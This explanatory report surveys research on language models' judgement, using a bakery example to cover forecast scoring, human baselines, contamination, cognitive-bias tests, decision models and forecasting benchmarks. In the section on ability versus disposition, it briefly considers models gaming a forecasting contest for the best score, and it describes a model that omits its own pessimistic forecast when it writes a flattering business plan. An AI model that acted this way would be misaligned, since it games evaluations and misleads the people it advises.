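# How well language models make complex judgements, and whether they will improve

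## What counts as judgement in a language model, and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it on feedback. For some tasks, people compare its answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. For others, such as sums and computer code, a program checks and scores each attempt. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, note that abilities resembling reasoning and abstraction surprisingly appear to emerge from word prediction.

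Current models do very well on tasks with checkable answers. People also ask them which business plan to follow, which treatment to give or which research project to fund, and nobody knows the right answers to these questions when the choice is made. Researchers disagree about how well models handle such questions, partly because they measure performance differently. Two studies of the same model can reach opposite conclusions because they score different things or compare the model with different people.

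### Judgement, knowledge and calculation

Judgement means reaching a conclusion or choice when the evidence is incomplete and no rule or calculation settles the matter. Suppose the owner of a small bakery is thinking of opening a second shop. The rent on the empty unit is a matter of knowledge, and she can look it up. The sales she needs to break even are a matter of calculation. If rent, wages and other fixed costs come to £90,000 a year, and each pound of sales leaves her 60 pence after ingredients, she needs sales of £150,000 a year. She has to use judgement to decide whether customers will spend that much, and whether the chance is good enough to risk her savings on.

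The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, speaking to UBS, described judgement as a form of measurement in which a person places something on a scale, such as probability or size. He said it differs from other measurement because uncertainty is built into it. He separated error into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the scatter among answers to the same question. Researchers can compute both for a model as they do for people.

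Some scholars object to using the word "judgement" for a machine at all. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a model's "judgment" is only a set of probabilities for the next word, whereas a human judgement is a commitment, shaped by values, that somebody must answer for. Accountability matters whenever a person needs someone to take responsibility for a choice, but it does not determine whether the answers are good. A bakery owner can use an accurate estimate of her sales from a source with no stake in the result, much as she uses a weather forecast. The studies that follow therefore assess the quality of models' answers rather than their inner nature.

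### The five parts of a complex decision

A complex decision is a choice that requires framing the problem, finding options, predicting consequences, weighing values, and committing or revising. The bakery example involves all of these.

The owner first asks whether to take the second shop. A good adviser might ask what the shop is for. If the real trouble is that her ovens stand idle after ten in the morning, a second shop is only one way to use the spare capacity. Redefining the problem like this is called framing, and it changes which options she considers: supplying cafés, running a delivery van, taking a market stall for three months, or leaving things as they are.

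For each option she then needs predictions, such as how likely sales are to exceed £150,000 if she takes the unit on the high street, and how many of those customers would have gone to her first shop anyway. The first is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another event or choice occurs. She then has to weigh the forecasts against what she cares about, which may include her evenings, her debts and the jobs of her staff. Forecasts can't determine how much she should value an evening. Finally, she signs the lease or walks away. If she signs, she should know what sales figure after a year would make her close the shop, and she has to act on it when the time comes.

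Few tests cover every step of a judgement. Csaszar and colleagues gave models and people the same summaries, about 500 words each, of technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and asked which of two would raise more. The researchers had already framed the question, supplied the options and chosen money raised as the measure of value, so the test measured only prediction. A model could excel at it and still fail to suggest an option that nobody had listed, such as the bakery selling to cafés.

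### Outcomes, experts and checklists

A task is hard to verify when there is no quick, cheap and reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. To assess answers to such tasks, researchers wait for the outcome, check whether experts agree, or grade the answer against written criteria.

Scoring a model against outcomes can show that it is better than every available expert, because the score doesn't depend on any expert's opinion. But outcomes depend partly on luck. If the new shop has a 70% chance of breaking even, it still has a 30% chance of failing, so one failure doesn't show that the forecast was bad. It takes many cases to tell skill from luck. With the 30 projects in the Kickstarter tournament, a predicted ranking had to correlate with the final one at about 0.31 before Csaszar and colleagues could distinguish it from guessing (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). We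 also see only the result of the option taken. If the owner opens the shop, she never learns what the delivery van would have earned, however long she waits.

Measuring agreement with experts is quicker, and it catches gross mistakes, but it cannot show that a model is better than the experts. If experts answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, a model that is always right will agree with them on only 70% of the questions, while a model that copies their answers, including the errors, will score 100%. Csaszar and colleagues raise this problem about earlier work in which a model's ratings of start-up pitches correlated at 52% with those of venture capitalists. Without the outcomes, the agreement may reflect shared biases. The result also depends on which expert a researcher asks, and when. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes doctors who give different diagnoses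 to identical patients, and professionals whose decisions shift between morning and afternoon.

Written criteria come in two forms. A rubric lists general qualities, such as sound reasoning or clear communication, and the grader scores each one. A checklist names points that a good answer to one particular case should cover; for the bakery, one might be "checks whether the lease allows baking on site". Both can assess parts of a decision that outcomes don't measure, including how the problem was framed. But a checklist gives no credit for ideas its writer didn't think of, even better ones. Graders can also disagree under either method. In a test of business advice, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, found that two experts' scores for the same answers correlated at only 0.29 on the rubric and 0.52 on the checklist. The more specific criteria improved agreement, but it was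 still only moderate.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many studies use an AI grader, a language model that scores or compares answers. How far to trust an AI grader depends on the information it is given. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), the grader was given the expected answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it. It agreed with human graders in 99 of 100 cases. The AI grader in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) had to classify behaviour in conversations, and it agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 83.3% of cases. Its agreement with people tended to be lower where people agreed less with each other. On open questions, an AI grader is therefore weakest in the cases where a researcher would most like a second opinion. Even if it agreed perfectly with human graders, it would share their limits.

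### Scoring a forecast

When outcomes are available, the usual score for probabilities is the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one question is (p − y)², and the Brier score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. Suppose a model makes three forecasts for the bakery:

| Event within the first year | Forecast p | Outcome y | (p − y)² |
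| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival bakery opens on the street | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The landlord agrees to a longer lease | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sales pass £150,000 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |

The Brier score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Answering 50% to everything would have earned 0.25.

The error is squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their honest probabilities. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, lacks this property because forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same if the event happens.

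Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. A forecaster who knows only that a kind of event happens with frequency b has an expected score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance, with no difference in skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions of each type. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.10, even though the first would be more useful to someone worried about rare disasters.

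Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks worse, because 20% of her front-runners won when she had stated 10%, but her forecast is plainly more useful. It also has the better Brier score, roughly 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

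Many decisions require only a ranking of the options. Researchers score these rankings by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs placed in the right order. Four possible shop sites make six pairs. If a model ranks them A, B, C, D and their sales turn out in the order A, C, B, D, it gets one pair wrong and scores 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing scores 50% on average. Every wrong pair counts equally, so swapping the two worst sites lowers the score as much as swapping the two best, even if the owner would never have considered the worst two.

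### Better than whom?

The claim that a model is "better than humans" is meaningless without a specified human baseline, meaning the people the model is compared with and the conditions they worked under. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best model put 79% of pairs in the right order. The combined ranking of 346 managers got 56% right, and the strongest and weakest of three investors with business-school training scored 67% and 52%. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the best human figure as roughly 60%.) The best model beat them all, but a model at 60% would have beaten the managers and the weakest investor and lost to the strongest. With only three investors, the headline result could have depended on who happened to be recruited.

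The same pattern appears in forecasting. In the first results from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the best 2024 model had a Brier score of 0.122, level with the public's 0.121 and clearly worse than the 0.096 of superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The human scores are for each group's median forecast, which can cancel out individual errors. A model that scores worse than the group may therefore still do better than most of its members.

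Researchers choose human baselines for different purposes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the model. For *TasteVal* (2026), which tests the ability to plan experiments, researchers recruited 24 people with research experience close to the task and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of these experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. If a model and two experts were equally good, and luck decided the order, the model would come first only one time in three.

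Either choice is acceptable. For the bakery owner, the relevant comparison is with the advice she would otherwise get, perhaps from her accountant, rather than with the best retail analyst in the country. Readers need enough detail to tell which comparison a study made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires studies to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. It also warns that small samples produce noisy baselines.

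The choice of score can also reverse a comparison. On the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, the best Kickstarter investor beat the managers by 0.45 to 0.19. But when Csaszar and colleagues looked at each evaluator's top five picks, the managers' picks had raised 85% as much money as the true top five, and the investor's only 50%. The managers had ranked the mediocre projects poorly but spotted the big ones. With 30 projects, the gap in correlation could be chance, so this is weak evidence about managers and investors. Still, someone choosing five projects to fund and a researcher ranking all 30 could draw opposite conclusions from the same forecasts.

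### Answers already in the training data

All these scores measure judgement only if the model works out its answers. It may instead recall them because of contamination, which means that the training text contains the test answers or information that gives them away. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of economists who use language models to predict inflation from statements by the US central bank. A model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can recall the rise in inflation that followed a 2021 statement instead of inferring it from the statement.

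Testing a model on past events is tempting because the results come at once. In such a test, called a backtest, researchers ask the model to forecast from an earlier date using only what people knew then. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes the danger of temporal knowledge leakage, in which the model predicts accurately because it recalls the outcome. The model still has this knowledge after researchers remove suspect questions from the test. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that an inconclusive check for contamination does not guarantee that the test was clean.

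Answers can also leak in less obvious ways. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a tester in 2025 already has the answer, it must be "no", so a model that can work out the date of the test can answer without considering the queen's health. Search tools can leak answers too. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely associated with Wuhan only during the pandemic. They argue that nobody can rule out that leaks inflated published results, which is reason enough to discount strong claims based on backtests, though they do not claim to have proved this for any particular result.

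A prospective test avoids the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. Csaszar and colleagues chose projects launched after every model's training had ended, collected all predictions within 72 hours while fundraising was still open, and deposited them in a public archive before anyone knew the results. This method is practical for forecasts about next month, but a model that forecasts the next ten years will be out of use before its forecast can be checked. Even in a prospective test, a model with web search can copy a probability from a betting market on the same question, and its score will then reflect the traders' judgement.

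### Ability and disposition

A good score shows that a model can produce good judgements under test conditions, but not that it is disposed to do so in use. People show the same gap. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had arranged his answers "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. When many questions depend on a single event, such as an election, a forecaster can pick one result and answer every other question as if that result were certain. This fails badly half the time, but when the guess is right, the forecaster may score higher than those who stated their honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether current models do anything like this, but anyone who picks the highest scorer out of many models risks picking one whose score came from a lucky gamble.

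A model can make a good forecast and then fail to use it when giving advice. Suppose the bakery owner asks a model for the chance that sales will pass £150,000, and it gives 30%. The next day she tells it how excited she is about the new shop and asks for help with the business plan. It writes a confident plan that never mentions the 30%. A forecasting test would have recorded the model's ability, but she did not benefit from it. This failure calls for different instructions or training, whereas poor forecasts call for better information or a more capable model.

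The gap can also make a model look worse than it is. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023, a month past its official limit, it gave the correct date. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Even so, a tester who had tried only the first version of the prompt would have marked the model down.

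## Do language models make the same errors of choice as people?

Psychologists have devised many experiments that show consistent errors in how people choose. Some have a best answer that the experimenter can calculate. Others ask the same question in two forms that should get the same answer, so any difference between the answers is an error. Researchers now give these experiments to language models, and the results depend heavily on how recent the model is. Recent models make few errors on standard probability problems. They still respond to details that shouldn't matter, though often not in the way people do.

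### Decks, boxes and changing rules

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave three standard tasks to five models, and gave each task to a different group of 120 students in Xi'an, China. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The researchers reworded the tasks and changed the payoffs because the models' training data may have included descriptions of the originals.

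In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws from four decks of cards for 80 rounds without knowing what they contain. Two decks give large gains on every draw, but their occasional penalties outweigh those gains. The other two give smaller gains but leave the player with more points over time. For example, a bad deck might give 100 points a draw and take away 1,250 on one draw in ten, while a good deck gives 50 and takes away 250 on one draw in ten. On average, the player loses 25 points a draw from the bad deck and gains 25 from the good one, but a player who hasn't yet drawn a penalty will prefer the bad deck. All five models chose the good decks more often than the students did.

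The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task tests whether a player notices that a rule has changed. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number of symbols, and is told only whether each match was correct. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. Four models did better than the students who took the test, and DeepSeek-R1 did as well as the students. Those four models' errors mostly came from continuing to apply the old rule, whereas the students made more random errors.

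In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players know the odds. One of ten boxes, some red and some blue, hides a coin. The player guesses the colour of that box and stakes 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95% of their current points on the guess. The models almost always chose the more common colour, which is the better choice, but the students often did not when the split was as close as six to four. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 outscored the students, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini did worse.

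The students adjusted their stakes to the odds far more than the models did. They staked around a quarter of their points at six to four and much more at nine to one. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini staked about 90% whatever the odds. Li and colleagues treat a 95% stake in every round as the optimum, because it gives the highest expected score. But consider a player with 100 points and two rounds at six to four. Staking 95% each time gives an average of about 142 points, made up of a 36% chance of 380 and a 64% chance of fewer than 10. Staking 25% gives an average of only 110, but the worst possible result is 56. Many sensible people would take the second plan. The models came close to the optimum for a player who cares only about the average, which is a choice of values that the scoring rule had already made. (The students were unimpressed in any case: told how well the models had scored, they still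 showed little interest in an AI's help.)

### Familiar biases in older and newer models

*AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, an association of operations researchers, describes 18 tests for particular human biases in ChatGPT, using the models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ChatGPT showed human-like biases in nearly half of them. One was the conjunction fallacy, in which people who read about a politically active woman called Linda judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. ChatGPT was also overconfident and preferred options with known odds. But it did not keep spending on something because it had already spent money on it, as people often do. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at the mathematical problems but sometimes more biased on those that called for judgement.

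*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between preferences and beliefs. In one of its preference tests, you are given $1,000 and must choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. In a second version, you are given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain $500 in the first case and gamble in the second, even though both cases offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

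On six questions of this kind, Claude 2 gave one human-like answer and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to interpret evidence, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two correct answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback passes on human preferences, while larger models are better at finding the statistical truth. All the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

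Tests on 2026 models support the half of this pattern that concerns beliefs. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, among others. Some of the problems involved combining a test result with a base rate, meaning how common something is to begin with. Suppose 1% of a factory's parts are faulty, and a scanner flags 90% of the faulty parts and 10% of the sound ones. People asked for the chance that a flagged part is faulty often answer something near 90%. But of 10,000 parts, the scanner flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so the answer is 90 / 1,080, or 8.3%. The models were almost exactly right on such problems. Jhang also did not confirm any tendency to favour an option because it was the status quo or the default, although a test that finds no effect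 can't rule out a small one.

The format of a problem may still matter. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, made small errors when Jhang set out the figures in a structured form. Its errors averaged about 30 percentage points on four problems of the same general kind written as stories, which is how people usually describe their decisions. This is only weak evidence, because there were just four stories and the model ran on a different service.

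Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, is harder to assess. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six biases in versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Its 30 scenarios came from the 30,000 tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). Each model answered every scenario with and without an irrelevant feature, such as an anchor. The bias score is the change in the model's average answer divided by the length of the scale, and it is positive if the change is in the same direction as in people. If an anchor moves the average from 4 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 3 / 10, or +0.3.

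Only anchoring clearly biased the models in the same direction as people. Framing a choice as a gain or a loss reliably moved them in the opposite direction. A researcher who tested only for human errors would have missed this dependence on wording. Models that wrote out their reasoning first were no less biased than those that answered at once. This is weak evidence about long deliberation, because GPT-5.1 wrote fewer than 120 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on average, however many Kraishan allowed. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but with so few scenarios the result could be due to chance.

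Jhang, by contrast, found that random numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models are newer, but the questions were also different. Jhang asked for factual quantities, and GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many of the answers in a preliminary check that Jhang dropped that model from the formal test of anchoring. An anchor has little effect when the model can recall the answer. Kraishan's scenarios asked for a manager's estimates, which are closer to the bakery owner's sales forecast. If she mentions that she would love to sell £300,000 a year, that figure may raise the model's estimate, so she would do better to leave it out.

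### Steady answers and small changes

A model can calculate the right answer and then choose something else. Suppose a bakery owner has to decide each night how many loaves to bake before she knows the demand. If a loaf costs £1 to make and sells for £4, an extra loaf gains her £3 if it sells and loses her £1 if it doesn't. She should keep adding loaves until the chance of selling the next one falls to 25%. If demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, she should bake about 75 loaves. If a loaf costs £3 to make, she should bake about 25. People tend to bake too few in the first case and too many in the second.

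CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* reports experiments in which Chen Zhi and two colleagues gave problems of this kind to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B. The models repeated the human pattern, and in the low-margin case GPT-4 over-ordered by 70% more than people did. GPT-4 would work out the best order correctly and then change it for "risk management", even in a version where every order was sure to make a profit. This resembles the gap between ability and disposition, and could easily mislead a reader who checks the calculation but not the final number. Supplying the formula helped considerably. Chen says that biases persist in newer models, though their causes are not always the same.

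Models' answers contain much less noise than people's. NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises experiments by Yuanjun Feng, Vivek Choudhary and Yash Raj Shrestha, in which models repeatedly gave the same answer to the same scenario. But when the researchers changed a scenario slightly, the models' answers often shifted more than people's. Repeating a question word for word therefore makes a model look more consistent than it is. The order of options can also affect models' answers, for instance when they compare research proposals.

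Low noise also limits what a user can gain by asking a model again. When ten people estimate the bakery's sales, many of their errors cancel out in the average, but ten answers from one model are likely to share the same error. Asking for several estimates at once doesn't reliably help either. When Jhang requested five weighted estimates instead of one, some errors fell and others rose. The worst result came when the open model gpt-oss-120b rated how likely an event was just after reading that it had happened. Requesting five estimates increased its error on this task by about 10 percentage points.

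### Moral choices

Moral dilemmas rarely have an agreed answer, but researchers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. According to the news site PsyPost, the models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting.

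A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question, which people did not do. If an employee asks such a model whether she should report a colleague's fraud, and on another day asks whether she should keep quiet about it, the model may answer "no" both times. One can defend reporting the fraud or staying silent, but no moral theory supports rejecting both.

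Even the labels on the options can change a model's choice. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) found that models' choices about whom a self-driving car should spare shifted when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". So some of the moral preferences that earlier studies attributed to models may have come from the layout of the prompt.

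### Models built to choose

Developers have recently built general decision models, which take a situation and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option instead of a written answer. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 model configurations on JEVal, a set of 11,257 questions drawn from 36 existing datasets. Jev, a general decision model from the company TypeSafe AI, answered 78.4% correctly. SII-Decision-27B, which the researchers built, reached 79.2%, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, reached 80.9%.

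The decision models did best when the evidence was in the text they were given. Two of them beat every other configuration on questions about long documents. In medicine, finance and law, where a model needs knowledge that isn't in the text, the best decision model scored three to six points below the best general model.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities were right. In each of 100 problems, someone draws a ticket at random from a set of 100, of which, for example, 36 have the letter A and the rest are split among B, C and D. Jev always picked the most common letter, but gave it an average probability of 89%, when the true average was 36%. Several general models that reasoned before answering gave almost exact probabilities, so this is a weakness of Jev rather than of language models as a whole.

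Surprisingly, Jev's confidence matched its accuracy quite well on the main benchmark, probably because each question there has one correct answer, so being 89% sure of an option can be reasonable. "Which letter is most likely?" also has one correct answer, but the most likely letter can still be unlikely to be drawn. Confusing the chance that the answer is correct with the chance that the letter is drawn can be expensive. If a project gains £50,000 when it succeeds and loses £50,000 when it fails, a 36% chance of success means an average loss of £14,000, but mistaking that chance for 89% makes it look like an average gain of £39,000.

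Small errors also add up over a long task. In simulated customer service work, Duan and colleagues let Jev choose each action while another model wrote the messages. The typical case finished sooner, but the share of cases resolved fell from 77.6% to 66.1%. Wrong choices led to repeated searches and retries, and some cases ran out of time.

### A procedure for choosing under uncertainty

Good probabilities still have to be combined with what the person wants. Decision theory does this with expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

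EU(option) = sum over states of P(state) × U(state, option)

A state is one way that the uncertain facts could turn out. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, turned this rule into a procedure of four steps:

1. The model lists the uncertain factors that affect the goal, and a few possible values for each. A state is one combination of these values.
2. It rates each value in words, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the words to numbers and multiplies them across factors, which assumes that the factors are independent.
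3. The model ranks small batches of outcomes, each made up of an option and a state. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the rankings to utilities by giving higher scores to outcomes that win more comparisons.
4. The program calculates the expected utility of each option and returns the highest.

Ten factors with three values each would give 59,049 states, so the program uses a random sample of them. A small example needs no sampling. Suppose the bakery owner is choosing between a second shop and a market stall, and the two uncertain factors are demand and whether a rival opens. The model's ratings convert to a 60% chance of strong demand and a 20% chance of a rival, so the probability of strong demand without a rival is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The utilities below run from 0 to 100.

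| State | Probability | Utility of shop | Utility of stall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong demand, no rival | 0.48 | 100 | 70 |
| Strong demand, rival | 0.12 | 50 | 65 |
| Weak demand, no rival | 0.32 | 20 | 55 |
| Weak demand, rival | 0.08 | 0 | 50 |
| **Expected utility** | | **60.4** | **63.0** |

The stall wins narrowly, although the shop has the best possible outcome. If the chance of strong demand were 70% instead of 60%, the shop would win by 67.8 to 64.5. The owner can see that her decision depends on this probability, which is hard to tell from a page of fluent advice.

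Liu and colleagues tested the DeLLMa procedure on which fruit a Californian farmer should plant and which share an investor should buy for a month. GPT-4 with DeLLMa found the best option in 73.3% of the farm problems and 64.2% of the share problems. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, found it in 33.3% and 35.0%. When the list of options was long, plain prompting often did worse than random guessing, because the models' answers followed the tone of the background documents instead of accounting for what might change.

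For GPT-4, most of the improvement seems to have come from comparing the options within concrete scenarios, and little from its forecasts. In a cheaper version of the farm test, it got 60.0% right with its own probabilities and 58.3% when the researchers made all values equally likely. Claude 3's score fell further, from 40.8% to 32.5%.

These scores rest on less evidence than they appear to, because the 120 farm problems are all the possible combinations of the same seven fruits in a single year. The most profitable fruit appears in 63 of them, so a method that always picked it when it was available would score at least 52.5%. The share problems also use only seven shares in one month. The third step has a problem too, because a ranking shows which outcome the owner prefers but not how much she prefers it, and expected utility depends on both. GPT-4's preferences agreed about 70% of the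 time with those of the researchers, who did the rating themselves, but only the bakery owner could supply her own.

### From the laboratory to open decisions

In a laboratory task, as in the Kickstarter tournament, the researchers fix the goal and the options in advance, and usually the odds too. The bakery owner has to settle most of these herself. Li and colleagues give the example of the Wright brothers, whose repeated crashes would have looked like poor choices to anyone maximising the payoff of each flight.

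A model with a low bias score does not necessarily have good judgement. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that mental shortcuts often serve people well, and that correcting one means choosing what to replace it with. If a car can only stay on course towards three pedestrians or swerve into one, neither option is neutral. Their argument is strongest where values are in dispute, and it does not justify a model's advice changing with the labels on the options.

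Failures of consistency are therefore more likely to carry over to open decisions than successes are. If the wording sways a model when the right answer is known, it can also do so when nobody knows the answer, and the error is then much harder to spot. But people can test for consistency without knowing the right answer. The bakery owner can ask about the second shop again with the options reversed, without the sales figure she hopes for, or as a question about whether to stay with one shop. If the recommendation changes, she learns that it depended on how she asked, though a recommendation that stays the same may still be wrong.

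## Can language models predict events as well as the best human forecasters?

Forecasting is the easiest part of a complex decision to score, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. In 2023, GPT-4's forecasts in a live tournament were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). A year later the best models forecast as well as the public, and by the summer of 2026 several AI systems did nearly as well as superforecasters. In September 2026, one of them won a tournament with hundreds of entrants. Forecasters disagree about how much of this success reflects judgement and whether the comparisons with people were fair.

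### How a forecasting system works

The best forecasting systems are language models inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, prompts and a working procedure. The forecasting website Metaculus uses very simple scaffolds to compare models. Each bot receives a question, the exact rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. Metaculus instructs the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to. It also tells the model to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability.

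More elaborate systems do their own research and combine several forecasts. Suppose the bakery owner wants to know the chance that a rival will open on her high street within a year. A system might work like this:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as which units are empty and who has applied for planning permission. It searches for each and discards old or irrelevant results.
2. It looks for a base rate. If bakeries opened on 4 of 40 similar streets last year, the base rate is 10%.
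3. Several models, or several runs of one model, adjust the base rate for the details of the case. Five runs might give 12%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 60%.
4. The system combines them. The average is 24%, but the median is 15%, which limits the damage if the fifth run misread a planning notice. Some systems have another model read all the reasoning and decide.
5. It corrects for past errors. If events that it rated at 15% have happened only 10% of the time, it lowers the final figure.

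The system built by the start-up Cassi AI follows the first four steps fairly closely. Another system, AIA Forecaster, adds a calibration step, according to *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026).

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the most prominent project was at least five years from a product, and few people would use a nasal spray every day to avoid a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, and nobody can check them before 2040.

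The extra machinery seems to help. Metaculus's simple bots often finished in the top ten in its earlier tournaments for AI systems, but none did in spring 2026. Combined forecasts from groups of two to ten leading bots were slightly better than those of the best bot alone, but larger groups did worse as weaker bots joined.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates and public statistics. One example from Karger and colleagues is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a set date. Forecasters answer each dataset question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that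 pays £1 and trades at 36 pence implies a probability of about 36%. The question set gives both people and AI systems this price, or the crowd's forecast on sites without trading, as it stood ten days before forecasts are due.

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's public data. AI developers have kept entering new systems since then, and these answer different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. The institute then converts the adjusted scores to the Brier Index, a scale on which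 always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system led the AI entries with a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they claim a difference. These results don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute says only that the results fit parity better than a win for AI.

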